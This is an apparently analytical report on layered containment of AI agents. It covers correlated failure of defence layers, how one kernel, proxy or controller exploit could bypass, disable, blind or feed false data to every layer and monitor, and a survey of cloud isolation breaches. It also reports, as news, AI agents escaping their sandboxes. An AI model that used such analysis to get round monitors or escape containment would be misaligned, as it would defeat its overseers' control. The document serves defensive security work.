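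Two layers with the same miss rate overlap completely only if ρ is 1, but when the rates differ, complete overlap occurs at a lower correlation. For example, a layer that misses 20% adds nothing to one that misses 10% once ρ reaches about 0.67, because it then misses everything that the better layer misses. In principle, ρ can also be negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses, and the pair's combined miss rate is then lower than the product of their individual rates. The correlations measured so far between AI defences are mostly less encouraging, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an experiment in which every measurable pair had a positive correlation.

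A low correlation between pairs of layers is weak evidence of how often a larger stack fails together. In the example with a c of 1%, the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.08, but the rate at which all four fail together is about 70 times the product of their measured miss rates. The identity covers only two layers, and no set of pairwise correlations is enough to work out the rate for four. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of simultaneous failure that give identical results for every pair of components but different results for larger groups.

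Some shortcuts for larger stacks are misleading for this reason. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots, first multiplies the rates at which attacks bypass each layer, then warns that layers which all interpret the meaning of a message will tend to fail together. Its correction raises the independent product to the power 1 − ρ and multiplies the result by the worst layer's bypass rate raised to the power ρ. If the layers have the same bypass rate, this is right when ρ is 0 or 1. For values in between, the estimate keeps falling toward zero as layers are added. With layers that miss 10% and a ρ of 0.3, it gives a joint miss rate of about 8 in 10,000 for four layers and 5 in 100 million for ten. If the ten layers shared a kernel that failed in 1% of attempts, the true joint miss rate would be at least 1%.

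### Applying the models to AI agents

The nuclear industry can estimate the values in these models because it has recorded failures for decades, but new data are becoming scarce. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year at US plants from 1997 to 2001, and only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Complete losses of a group fell from 5.0 a year to 0.5. This decline is presumably good for the plants, but it will make the estimates harder, and Ma and colleagues think the industry may need a new method.

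Dividing the records by cause leaves even less data for each estimate. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) found that about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an "error factor" above 20, meaning roughly that the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times its middle. They would treat such estimates as undetermined. They add that when there are few failures to count, the result mostly reflects the analyst's starting estimate.

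Wishart and colleagues also object to including some joint failures in the statistics. When the cause is extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake, the two-component alpha factor is about 22 in 100, roughly ten times the average. They argue that these failures follow from one identifiable event rather than happening at random, and that analysts should model that event directly, as the company does with its kernel.

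No comparable record exists for AI containment. The 10% miss rates and the 1% chance of a shared failure in the example are illustrative, and the company cannot replace them with figures for pumps, which do not fit even other plant equipment. In the starting estimates that Ma and colleagues describe, the alpha factors for pumps are 40–70% below the general average, while those for strainers, which keep debris out of water systems, are two to three times the average. Software also changes faster than pumps do, so a single update could make an old estimate of c useless. And unlike the usual causes of pump failure, an attacker or a misbehaving agent can deliberately target the weakest part of the system.

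Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate c and the correlations between layers from attack exercises, and include the results in the evidence for releasing a system. The paper's own experiment compares how ten models answer risky requests, so it doesn't measure how often a stack of layers fails together.

The company can still use the formula to work out how precise its estimate of c has to be. Shared failures make up more than half of the joint miss rate when c exceeds the product of the layers' own miss rates, which is 1 in 10,000 in the example. Above that point, removing the shared cause would lower the joint miss rate more than adding a fifth layer, whether c is 1% or 0.1%. So the company only needs to know whether a fault in its kernel or controller would defeat the whole stack in more than 1 in 10,000 attempts.

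## The argument that one exploit can defeat every layer

Whether a fault defeats the whole stack depends on what it does to each layer and on what still works afterwards. An *exploit* is a way of using a flaw in software to do something the software should prevent. The argument that one exploit in a shared component can defeat every layer has four premises:

- Every layer relies on the shared component.
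- A flaw in the component would take away what each layer relies on.
- The contained workload, meaning the agent and every program it starts, can reach the component.
- When the layers lose what they rely on, they neither stop the workload nor raise an alarm.

If all four premises are true, one flaw can defeat the stack. To estimate c, the chance of a shared failure per attempt, the example company would also need to know how likely it is that such a flaw exists and that the agent finds and uses it. But the company can use the premises to decide which faults to count in c, since a fault that makes any premise false leaves some protection in place.

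### Whether every layer relies on the component

The example company's earlier table listed three facts about each layer: where it runs, where its evidence comes from, and what carries out its decision. A layer relies on a component if any of the three depends on that component. For instance, a monitor moved to another machine would still rely on the host's kernel if that kernel wrote the only record the monitor reads.

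Moving a layer often just changes which component it relies on. The NIST guide *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018) compares places to put a monitor that watches a virtual machine. A monitor inside the machine has a good view of the running code, but an attack on the machine's operating system also disables the monitor. The guide instead recommends a separate, hardened virtual machine that inspects the watched one through the hypervisor. A flaw in the watched machine's kernel can't disable that monitor, but both machines still run on one hypervisor, so the argument that one exploit can defeat every layer still applies to the hypervisor.

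In the guide, Chandramouli treats everything inside a virtual machine as untrusted, including its kernel. The trusted components are the hardware, the part of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart, and the host's operating system if the hypervisor runs on top of one. Chandramouli also warns that compromising one hypervisor can lead to the compromise of many virtual machines.

Amazon Web Services has a similar arrangement in Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on shared servers. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the program Amazon wrote to create a microVM for each piece of customer code. One server holds hundreds or thousands of these microVMs, and the server's monitoring and logging programs run beside them on the host's Linux kernel. Customer code would control those programs if it took over the host's kernel, but not if it took over only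 the kernel inside its own microVM.

### What a flaw takes away

Some flaws let code crash a component, some let it read memory it shouldn't see, and some give it control. If the example company's kernel crashes, all four layers stop, but the agent stops too, so no data leaves. Chandramouli describes a crash flaw in which a hypervisor that fails to check a virtual machine's requests properly can bring down the entire host. When a flaw becomes public, it isn't always clear how much it lets an attacker do. According to Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available*, the published demonstration of a July 2026 flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, only crashes the host, though some reports claim that a full exploit exists.

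A flaw that only reveals memory does not remove any of the container's limits, but it could expose the service credential that the checker, the proxy and the monitor all hold on the host. The company would then have to work out what someone with that credential can do.

A workload can also weaken a layer without exploiting a flaw, by using so much memory or processor time that a monitor on the same machine falls behind. Chandramouli lists this as a threat and recommends capping each virtual machine's share of those resources. The container's restrictions would still hold, so this does not defeat every layer, but it might let the agent act before the monitor detects it.

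Control of the component is the serious case, and it can defeat a layer in four ways. A layer is *bypassed* if it works properly but the harmful action takes a route it does not cover. It is *disabled* if it stops running or runs with its rules switched off. It is *blinded* if it runs but stops receiving evidence, and *fed false data* if the evidence it receives is wrong.

The table below applies this to the example company. Each cell gives the guarantee that would no longer hold if the workload controlled the component or, in the last column, obtained the credential.

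| Layer | Kernel | Network path (the proxy) | Orchestration layer (the controller) | Credentials (the shared service credential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command checker | Only approved commands run | The checker receives the verdict that its language model gave | The checker follows the company's instructions | Requests to the controller in the checker's name come from the checker |
| Container limits | The agent's code stays within its limits | The agent's code acts only from inside the container | The container runs with the limits the company chose | None, unless the credential can change settings |
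| Outbound filter | All outgoing traffic passes through the filter | The filter blocks whatever breaks its rules | The filter applies the company's rules | Requests to the controller in the proxy's name come from the proxy |
| Monitor | The monitor keeps running, and the kernel's record is true | The monitor receives its model's real verdict, and its alarms get out | Alerts stay on, and a request to stop the container works | Requests to stop the container come from the monitor |

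A workload that took over the kernel would bypass the checker and the filter, disable the container limits, and either disable the monitor or feed it false data. Because one takeover defeats the layers in different ways, this is a common-cause failure but not, strictly, a common-mode one. If an attacker took over the controller instead, every layer would keep running and look healthy, but with settings the attacker chose.

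The entries in the credentials column depend on what the credential permits. If it only lets a program read its own settings and ask for the container to stop, a thief could learn the filter's rules and cause outages, but every layer would keep working. If it also permits changing settings, a thief would effectively control the controller.

The network column includes a takeover of the proxy, which the company left out of its fault tree for stolen data. A crash of the proxy closes the only way out, but a takeover leaves it open and unfiltered. The company's alarms to its staff also leave through the proxy, as do the checker's and the monitor's requests to their language models. If the proxy decrypts that traffic to inspect it, whoever controls the proxy can change the models' answers.

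That leaves only the container limits, which do not apply to the proxy because it runs outside the container. If the proxy's account on the server can read customer data, a takeover of the proxy (X) is a cut set of one, like K and S. If it can't, the agent can get the data only if the container limits also leave it within reach, which adds the term X·L to the tree.

### Whether the workload can reach the component

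A serious flaw does no harm if the workload cannot trigger it. Whether a workload can trigger a kernel flaw depends mainly on the type of sandbox. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places the main types on a spectrum by how much work they move out of the host's kernel.

The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox that began at Google, describe code in an ordinary Linux container as "only one system call away from host compromise", because it can make system calls to the same kernel that enforces the container's limits. An administrator can make the container safer by blocking some of these calls, but blocking more of them breaks more programs. Agache and colleagues note that a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls, and they cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224.

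gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux, and it answers the code's system calls itself. It still has to ask the host's kernel for some things. Reading a file, for example, may lead the Sentry to make a read request of its own, but gVisor's *Security Model* rules out passing a call through directly. Strict limits also apply to the Sentry's own calls, and by default it can't create new network sockets on the host.

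To take over the host, an agent would normally have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel. gVisor's developers stress that the two share no code. In common-cause terms, this removes a coupling factor, because a programming error in one is unlikely to exist in the other. But the host's kernel also enforces the limits on the Sentry, so exploiting a kernel flaw that the Sentry's few permitted calls could trigger would remove those limits too.

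A microVM has its own full kernel, and the code inside can use all of that kernel's features. On the host, the code can reach only KVM and the program that emulates the virtual machine's devices. QEMU, a widely used program of this type, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker has about 50,000 and emulates only a few devices. Agache and colleagues also designed it to handle disk blocks instead of file systems, because file systems are large and complicated and sharing them would expose more of the host's kernel. A wrapper called the jailer limits Firecracker to 24 system calls and 30 ioctls in case code from the microVM breaks into it.

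Firecracker still depends heavily on Linux. It uses the host kernel's scheduler, memory manager, disk handling and network interfaces, and KVM adds another 120,000 lines to that kernel. Agache and colleagues chose this design partly because good schedulers can take decades to develop and partly because Amazon's operators already knew Linux well. They accept that it makes the trusted computing base larger. The host kernel also enforces the jailer's limits.

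| | Linux container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the code's system calls | The host's kernel | The Sentry, a separate kernel for each sandbox | The microVM's own kernel |
| What the sandbox still uses on the host | The whole kernel, apart from blocked calls | A short list of system calls, the scheduler and the limits on resources | KVM, the scheduler, memory management, disk and network handling |
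| What the code has to defeat to control the host's kernel | The host's kernel | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | KVM directly, or the Firecracker program and then the host's kernel |

So one exploit may be enough even against a microVM, because KVM is part of the host's kernel and code inside the microVM can reach it directly, though only part of it. The KVM flaw that Ubuntu describes affects nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). If the company doesn't let its microVMs use that feature, the agent should have no way to trigger the flaw.

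These counts of lines and calls show how much code an attacker could work on, not the probability of a successful exploit. Some evidence suggests that which code is exposed matters as well as how much. Agache and colleagues cite research that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used parts of the code, and in their experience programs like Firecracker mostly use those parts. gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself, because the host kernel's code for emulating devices can be more complex than a simple system call.

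Access to special hardware can let a workload reach more of the system. When a sandbox needs a graphics processor, gVisor relays the code's requests to the driver in the host's kernel, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. Chandramouli warns that a virtual machine controlling a device that reads and writes memory directly could use it to reach memory belonging to the hypervisor or to other virtual machines. Chandramouli's guide therefore requires hardware that checks each of the device's memory accesses.

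The processor is another shared component. *Side-channel attacks* infer secret data from effects such as timing, without needing a forbidden system call. gVisor leaves the defence to the host's kernel and hardware. Amazon's defences include turning off a feature that lets two programs share one processor core. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all such attacks. Side channels reveal data but don't give control, so the main danger for the example company is again exposure of the credential.

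The controller is harder for the agent to reach than the kernel, because it runs on a separate machine and accepts only programs that hold the credential. The agent can't read that credential from inside the container while the kernel is sound, but three layers keep it on the server that runs the kernel, so an agent that controls the kernel can read it. The columns of the table are therefore not independent, and one kernel exploit could break the guarantees in all four.

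The workload may also not need to attack its sandbox. "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture," gVisor's developers write, noting that an attacker can exploit a vulnerable network service on the host instead. The Stack reported that this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes through a flaw in a software-download proxy they had permission to use. gVisor doesn't help either if an attacker compromises the software that starts containers and has it start one without gVisor.

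### Whether the layers stop the workload or raise an alarm

A layer *fails closed* if its failure blocks the activity it guards, and *fails open* if the activity continues. The same layer can do either, depending on its settings. If the example company's command checker crashes, the scaffolding can drop every command until the checker is running again, or it can run them unchecked. The company's monitor fails open, because the container keeps running when the monitor stops reporting.

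A system can fail closed only if some working part of it detects that a layer is no longer effective. This is possible when a layer is disabled or blinded, because it stops sending signals or receiving evidence. Detection is much harder when the workload has bypassed the layer or is feeding it false data. The layer then runs normally, so a rule that stops the agent when the monitor stops reporting would never trigger.

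Having the host report on its own condition does not solve this. In *attestation*, a machine produces signed evidence of the software it is running. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) considers a design in which part of the Linux kernel does this for containers. The containers can reliably report on their own state if the kernel is completely trustworthy. If it isn't, the guidance relies on a separate chip to sign the keys that the containers use for their reports. The example company has no such chip, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could make the host report that the limits were still in place when they weren't.

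Automatic recovery can also undo a safe failure. Some orchestration systems restart containers on another machine when their host fails, as Chandramouli and colleagues explain. This is useful for a website, but it gives an agent that has just crashed its host another attempt, unless the company configures the controller to leave such containers stopped until someone has looked at them.

### Protection that survives the exploit

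The best counterexamples to the argument are layers that finish their work before the exploit happens or do it where the exploit can't reach.

A kernel exploit cannot defeat a check completed before execution, because if the command checker refuses a command, the exploit code never runs. Suppose the agent proposes code that would take over the kernel in 1% of attempts. If the checker refuses 90% of those commands, takeovers happen in 0.1% of attempts. Event K in the company's fault tree already accounts for this, since it covers only code that ran. But the 90% may be optimistic, because the checker can approve a script without analyzing what it does.

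Records already sent to another machine also survive, provided the sender can't delete them there. An agent that controls the kernel can falsify every later record, but the early ones may be the most useful, because finding and testing an exploit often takes several tries, and some of them fail visibly. The records help only if a person or program reads them in time. A company that reviews its logs on Mondays might not learn until Monday that its data left on Friday. The example company would also have to send records continuously, because the agent could change any still waiting on the server when it took over.

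A monitor that reads the model's traffic outside the sandbox is perhaps the strongest counterexample. The company's agent needs the outside firm's language model to choose each new step. A monitor on the firm's side could read each request and reply without using the company's kernel, proxy or controller. It could also stop the agent by having the firm refuse further requests, even if the agent had taken over the whole server.

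This monitor also has limits. It receives the results of commands only through the scaffolding's reports, which an agent in control of the kernel could alter. Cutting off the model would not stop a script that is already running, or an agent that could get access to another model. Recordings of the model's work also give no warning if nobody reads them. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that such recordings appeared to be the only monitoring of the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped.

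The remaining counterexample is a layer that fails closed when a regular signal stops. The monitor could send a message every few seconds to a switch on another machine, and the switch would cut the server's network connection if the messages stopped. A crash or forced shutdown of the monitor would then stop the data from leaving. But an agent that controls the kernel could keep the messages going, because the program that sends them runs on that kernel. The company would also lose its connection whenever the monitor broke down for a harmless reason.

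Cutting the connection is harder on a server that many virtual machines share. The usual response to an attack from an ordinary server is to switch off its physical network port, but Chandramouli points out that this is impractical when several virtual machines use the port. The guide recommends disabling the offending machine's virtual network card instead. But the virtual network is part of the hypervisor platform, so that option is gone if the agent has taken over the hypervisor. The only option left is to switch off the physical port, which stops every other workload on the server.

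### When one exploit is enough

For the example company, all four premises hold for a kernel takeover. Each layer relies on the kernel, control of the kernel removes a guarantee from each layer, code in the container can send it system calls, and the monitor fails open. The premises also hold for a takeover of the controller if the agent can obtain a credential that changes settings. They do not all hold for a kernel crash, which stops the agent along with the layers. Moving the agent into gVisor or a microVM would weaken the third premise by making a kernel takeover less likely, but the other three would still hold.

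One exploit can defeat every layer if it gives the workload control of a component that all the layers still depend on when the harm occurs, and if nothing outside that component can stop the workload or report it. Prevention and detection can also fail at different rates. Suppose the agent takes over the kernel in 1% of attempts, and a monitor on the model provider's side raises an alarm in 90% of those cases, but always after the data has gone. The company would lose data in 1% of attempts but fail to find out in only 0.1%.

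## Cloud isolation breaches and what the affected systems shared

Cloud providers face the example company's problem on a much larger scale. They run programs on shared equipment for customers who have no reason to trust one another, and they promise to keep those customers apart. A customer who tries to reach another customer's data is in much the same position as an agent that tries to leave its container. Since 2018, researchers have broken this separation through container software, GPU tools, cluster controllers, management programs, hypervisors and processors.

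### Container runtimes and the kernel

A *container runtime* is the program that asks the kernel to create a container and apply its limits. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes runc as the default runtime for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes. runc normally has high privileges on the host, and each container's limits hold only if runc has set them up correctly.

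Flaws in runc disclosed in 2019, 2024 and 2025 each allowed a malicious container to take over its host. The 2019 flaw let the container overwrite the host's copy of runc. The January 2024 flaw, disclosed by the security company Snyk, left the container with an open link to a directory on the host, through which it could reach the host's other files. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three more flaws on behalf of runc's developers.

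When runc starts a container, it blocks access to certain files that control the kernel's settings. Each of the 2025 flaws let a malicious container interfere with this setup and gain a way to change those files. The container could then crash or take over the host.

Many hosts had another defence, AppArmor or SELinux, which are parts of the Linux kernel that label each program and use the label to restrict what it can do. The default AppArmor rules in Docker and Podman would have blocked the first flaw, and the default SELinux rules should have blocked the second. But runc also applies these labels when it starts a container, and the third flaw could prevent it from doing so. An administrator might have counted runc's file protection and the labels as two layers, even though both depended on runc.

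Sarai recommends *user namespaces* against the first two flaws. This kernel feature can turn the administrator account inside a container into an ordinary account outside it. The kernel's normal file permissions then stop the container from changing the protected files, even if runc has left them exposed. For the third flaw, Sarai advises running runc itself without administrator rights, which blocks most of the unwanted changes.

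In all three attacks, the attacker needs some control over how a container starts, for example by supplying its image (the package of files it starts from) or the instructions for building that image. A coding agent that builds and starts its own containers on the company's server could therefore use these attacks, but an agent that only runs commands in a container prepared by someone else could not.

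Switching to another runtime might not have helped. Sarai reports that crun and youki appeared to have similar flaws, even though other teams wrote them in other programming languages. He attributes this to the underlying mistakes being very easy to make. The runc team had also known that an attack like the third was possible. Its 2019 fix for a related flaw was limited, and it was still working on a fuller fix when researchers reported the new flaw. The November 2025 releases contained more than 20 patches.

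In the example company's fault tree, event K stood for the agent's code taking control of the host's kernel, but none of the runc flaws depended on a mistake in the kernel. The company should define K as the agent gaining full control of the host by any route. Otherwise its estimate of c, the chance of a shared failure, will be too low.

Restrictions inside the kernel can also have flaws. In 2026, the security company Qualys found several in AppArmor. According to Tenable's *Ubuntu 24.04 LTS : Linux kernel (Azure FIPS) vulnerabilities (USN-8165-1)*, an ordinary user on the machine could use them to replace or remove AppArmor's rules, and possibly to escape a container.

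### GPU software

AI clouds also share the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the graphics processor (GPU) and driver on the host. Containers that run models usually need a GPU. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that allowed a container to take over its host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another flaw with the same result, disclosed in July 2025. As each container started, the toolkit ran a helper program with full privileges on the host, and the helper accepted settings from the container's image. Like the 2025 runc flaws, this one took effect before the container's limits were fully in place.

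Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025). An attacker also had to get a malicious image onto the machine, so not all of those environments could necessarily have been broken into. This would have been easy on an AI service that lets anyone run a container on shared GPU servers. The attacker could have signed up as a customer, then stolen or altered the data and models of everyone else on the same server.

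Wiz demonstrated the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July. Wiz concluded that providers using containers should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. If each customer had a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, the same attack would have given the attacker control of only a machine that no other customer used.

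The example company does not need the toolkit, because an outside firm runs its models. An AI developer that ran an agent's code and its monitor's model on the same GPU server would have to add the toolkit to its fault tree.

### Azurescape

Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, a service that runs customers' containers, gave each customer a separate virtual machine. *Finding Azurescape*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this separation failed in 2021. Unit 42 called it the first case in a public cloud of one customer being able to take over other customers' containers.

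The service kept many customers on each Kubernetes cluster. One cluster that Unit 42 examined had about 100 customer containers and 120 virtual machines. Escaping from the container was easy, because Microsoft was using a version of runc from October 2016 that had the flaw disclosed in 2019. But the escape only gave access to the virtual machine the container ran on, which had no other customers. Unit 42 could not reach neighbouring machines, probably because of a firewall. The version of Kubernetes was also years old, but Microsoft had fixed the most promising of its known flaws for an attacker in the programs that handled customers' requests.

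The separation failed because of a service credential. When customers asked to run a command in their own container, a Microsoft program called the bridge passed the request to their virtual machine with the bridge's own credential attached. The virtual machine did not need this credential, which allowed its holder to run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that ran the cluster controller. Someone who had taken over one virtual machine could therefore take over the whole cluster. The firewall between the machines then offered no protection, because the controller could reach all of them.

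Microsoft stopped the bridge from sending the credential. Unit 42 then found a second way to misuse the bridge with the same result, and Microsoft fixed that too. Unit 42 knew of no attacks that used either method. Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) reports no sign that anyone had accessed customer data. Microsoft told the customers whom the research might have affected to revoke any privileged credentials they had used on the service before 31 August 2021.

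### Two breaches of Azure Cosmos DB

Cosmos DB is Microsoft's main cloud database service. Each customer's account has a primary key that gives full access to its data and should be unavailable to other customers. In August 2021, Wiz found that customers could get each other's keys through Jupyter Notebook, a data analysis tool Microsoft had built into the service. Wiz linked several misconfigurations and, as its *ChaosDB explained* reports, gained access to the databases of several thousand customers through internal keys used to manage the service. Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* later revealed that Wiz had also obtained administrator access to more than 100 of the service's management panels.

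Microsoft disabled the notebook feature for everyone and told customers whose keys the research might have exposed to replace them. A Wiz spokesperson said there were 3,300 such customers, according to TechTarget's *Researchers discover critical flaw in Azure Cosmos DB*. Wiz thought the flaw had probably affected most Cosmos DB customers, since it had existed for months. Wiz answered "We don't know" when asked whether anyone had exploited it. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) reports that a search of internal logs found no unauthorised access except by the researchers. Microsoft also recommended firewall rules and private networks, which block connections from outside the permitted networks even if the person connecting has the key.

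Those network limits did not protect against CosmosEscape, a more serious breach of the same service that Wiz reported to Microsoft in November 2025 and made public in July 2026. According to Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, the breach gave access to every database on the service, including Microsoft's own, such as those behind Teams, Copilot and the identity service Entra ID.

The shared component was a program called the DB Gateway. It ran some customers' queries in a restricted environment, fetched the key for each database it had to reach, and enforced the network limits. Wiz escaped the restricted environment with a specially written query. Microsoft kept the databases on other machines, but the gateway needed access to them. Credentials on the gateway's cluster led to a single signing key that could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. The signing key also gave access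 to the store of customers' settings, where an attacker might have been able to change the network limits.

The example company's proxy has a similar combination of jobs. It handles content the agent has written, enforces the rules on outgoing traffic and holds a service credential.

Microsoft blocked the way into the gateway within 48 hours but did not finish replacing the key system in all regions until July 2026, so for about eight months a new flaw in the gateway could have given an attacker at least some of the same access. Microsoft searched for similar flaws and reported finding none. Its access logs recorded no activity except the researchers'. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) argues that the flaw matters less than how long it took to remove a secret shared across the whole service, and how little customers could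 do in the meantime.

### Hugging Face and Replicate

AI hosting companies run models that strangers upload, and some model formats can contain programs. In 2024, Wiz tested this on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into two years later. Hugging Face's verification layer scanned uploads and labelled some as dangerous, but the company still ran them because many users relied on their format.

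Wiz uploaded a model containing code Wiz had written, which ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster shared with other customers. Insecure default settings let the code take on the identity of the machine running the container. That identity gave it access to secrets that could have exposed other customers' models. Wiz recommended blocking containers from obtaining the machine's identity.

Hugging Face also hosts applications that customers write. Wiz found that the containers running these applications were well isolated, so it examined the system that builds them. That system stored finished container images in a registry that many customers shared, and Wiz could read and overwrite every image in it. An attacker could have put malicious code into another customer's application without escaping a container. Wiz recommended that Hugging Face require authentication for the registry. The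 two companies worked together on fixes, and Hugging Face adopted Wiz's security product.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* covers similar work on Replicate, another company that runs uploaded models. The container gave Wiz no easy way to reach the host and held no credential for the cluster controller. But it shared a network connection point with another container, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of requests from many customers. Wiz used that connection to read and change a request from a second account of its own. An attacker could have used it to see customers' prompts and alter the answers they received.

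The kernel enforced its configured limits, but the attack bypassed them. A stronger kernel or a microVM would not have helped if Replicate had left the connection and the queue unchanged. Wiz reported the problem in January 2024, and Replicate quickly fixed it. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

### OMIGOD

In 2021, the weak component on many Azure machines was a management program, Open Management Infrastructure (OMI). Wiz's *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021) explains that Azure installed it automatically on a customer's Linux machines when the customer turned on certain services, such as log collection. OMI ran with full administrator rights, and most customers had never heard of it. Wiz found that more than 65% of a small sample of Azure customers were at risk.

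Wiz found four flaws in OMI and named them OMIGOD. Three let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The fourth let an attacker do this over the network, without a password, if the machine accepted outside connections to OMI. Most Azure services that used OMI didn't open it to such connections, so ordinary network restrictions kept many machines safe from the worst flaw.

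Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021) lists Azure Security Center and Azure Sentinel, both security monitoring services, among the affected products. Customers had installed the vulnerable software to use these services. An intruder could therefore have gained full control of a machine through the program that collected its security logs.

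Microsoft released fixes for these flaws on 14 September. By 17 September, Wiz was seeing widespread attempts to exploit the flaws by botnets and by people trying to mine cryptocurrency. Azure was still installing the vulnerable version on new machines on 15 September, and Microsoft did not finish its automatic updates until around the end of the month. Some customers had to install the fix themselves.

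OMIGOD shows that an extra layer can reduce protection. Suppose the example company adds a fifth layer that misses 10% of harmful actions and depends on a program with full control of the host. By the earlier formula, the layer would stop about nine more harmful actions per 100,000 attempts. If the agent could take over the host through a flaw in the new program in more than nine attempts per 100,000, the company would be safer without the layer. Security software can also do damage without an attacker. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines.

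### Hypervisors and processors

Wiz's advice to use virtual machines makes isolation depend on the hypervisor, which can also have flaws. *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Roy, 2026) announced a flaw in KVM, Linux's own hypervisor, on 30 March 2026. Amazon employees had found it by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Januscape, the KVM flaw whose public demonstration crashes the host, followed in July and was in the same area of the code, which manages virtual machines' memory.

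The Januscape flaw had been in KVM for about 16 years, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, which reported no known real attacks at the time. The fix was one added line, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, but every affected host needed it. Cyso Cloud's *Preventive emergency maintenance on our cloud platform* says that the company had to carry out emergency work on its servers and that cloud providers across the industry use KVM. Servers at different providers can therefore share the same flaw.

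The hypervisor runs on the processor. To save time, modern processors start work on instructions before they know whether the program needs them or is allowed to run them. If the guess was wrong, they discard the results, but this work leaves traces in the processor's internal memory that an attacker can use to work out secret data. Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, let ordinary programs on most Intel processors read the kernel's memory. Foreshadow, disclosed that August, could expose data belonging to other virtual machines and data in Intel's SGX enclaves, an early form of confidential computing.

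Software makers reduced the danger from Meltdown by keeping most of the kernel's memory out of reach while ordinary programs were running. To reduce the danger from Foreshadow, hypervisors cleared one of the processor's internal memories before running a virtual machine. Some providers also had to stop different customers from using the same processor core at the same time. These fixes slowed some programs down.

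Researchers at ETH Zurich found another gap in 2025. Their attack, VMScape, exploited the part of the processor that guesses which instructions come next, which a virtual machine shares with the program that runs it on the host. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the attack worked on AMD's Zen processors and older Intel ones and leaked 32 bytes a second. At that rate a megabyte would take about nine hours, but the researchers extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes, and a service credential is similarly small. Linux distributions released patches, and Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) confirmed that existing protections could be applied.

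Other attacks of this type are much faster. *Training Solo*, a paper by the Amsterdam university research group VUSec, describes leaking kernel memory from recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes a second. The group also found two hardware flaws that broke the isolation between virtual machines and between virtual machines and the host.

Like other side-channel attacks, these only read data. They usually leave no trace in ordinary logs, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has used them.

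### How many faults each breach needed

The table shows how many faults an attacker needed to get past the promised separation, starting with the access that any customer or ordinary user had. The last column lists the protection that remained, or would have remained if the provider or customer had used it.

| Case | Shared component | Faults needed | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, 2019 and 2024 | Container runtime | One in each case | A separate virtual machine |
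| runc, 2025 | Container runtime | One, or two if security labels blocked the first | User namespaces or a separate virtual machine |
| NVIDIA toolkit, 2024 and 2025 | GPU software on the host | One in each case | A separate virtual machine |
| Azurescape, 2021 | Cluster controller and the bridge's credential | Two | None between customers on the same cluster |
| ChaosDB, 2021 | Internal management keys | Several | Customers' own network limits |
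| Hugging Face, 2024 | Cluster and image registry | Two for models, one for the registry | Isolation of running applications |
| Replicate, 2024 | Network connection and request queue | Several | Container limits, which protected the host |
| OMIGOD, 2021 | Management program | One | Network limits, against the remote flaw |
| CosmosEscape, disclosed 2026 | Database gateway and signing key | Two | None that customers controlled |
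| Januscape, 2026 | Hypervisor | One | Disabling nested virtualisation |
| Meltdown and Foreshadow, 2018; VMScape, 2025 | Processor | One in each case | Limits on actions, since the attacks only read data |

One fault was enough to break isolation in ten of the fifteen cases. Azurescape, ChaosDB, Replicate and CosmosEscape needed at least two, and Hugging Face had one weakness of each kind. The ten single-fault cases all involved faults in software or hardware on the machine running the attacker's code. The breaches that needed several faults involved services that many machines shared.

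Requiring two faults added little protection in some cases, because one of them was always present. CosmosEscape required both a flaw that let an attacker take over the database gateway (G) and a signing key that could open every account (M), so a fault tree would show G·M as a cut set of two. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000. But M was part of the design, so its probability was 100%, and the chance of a breach was the chance of G. The same applies to Azurescape, where the bridge sent its powerful credential with every such request.

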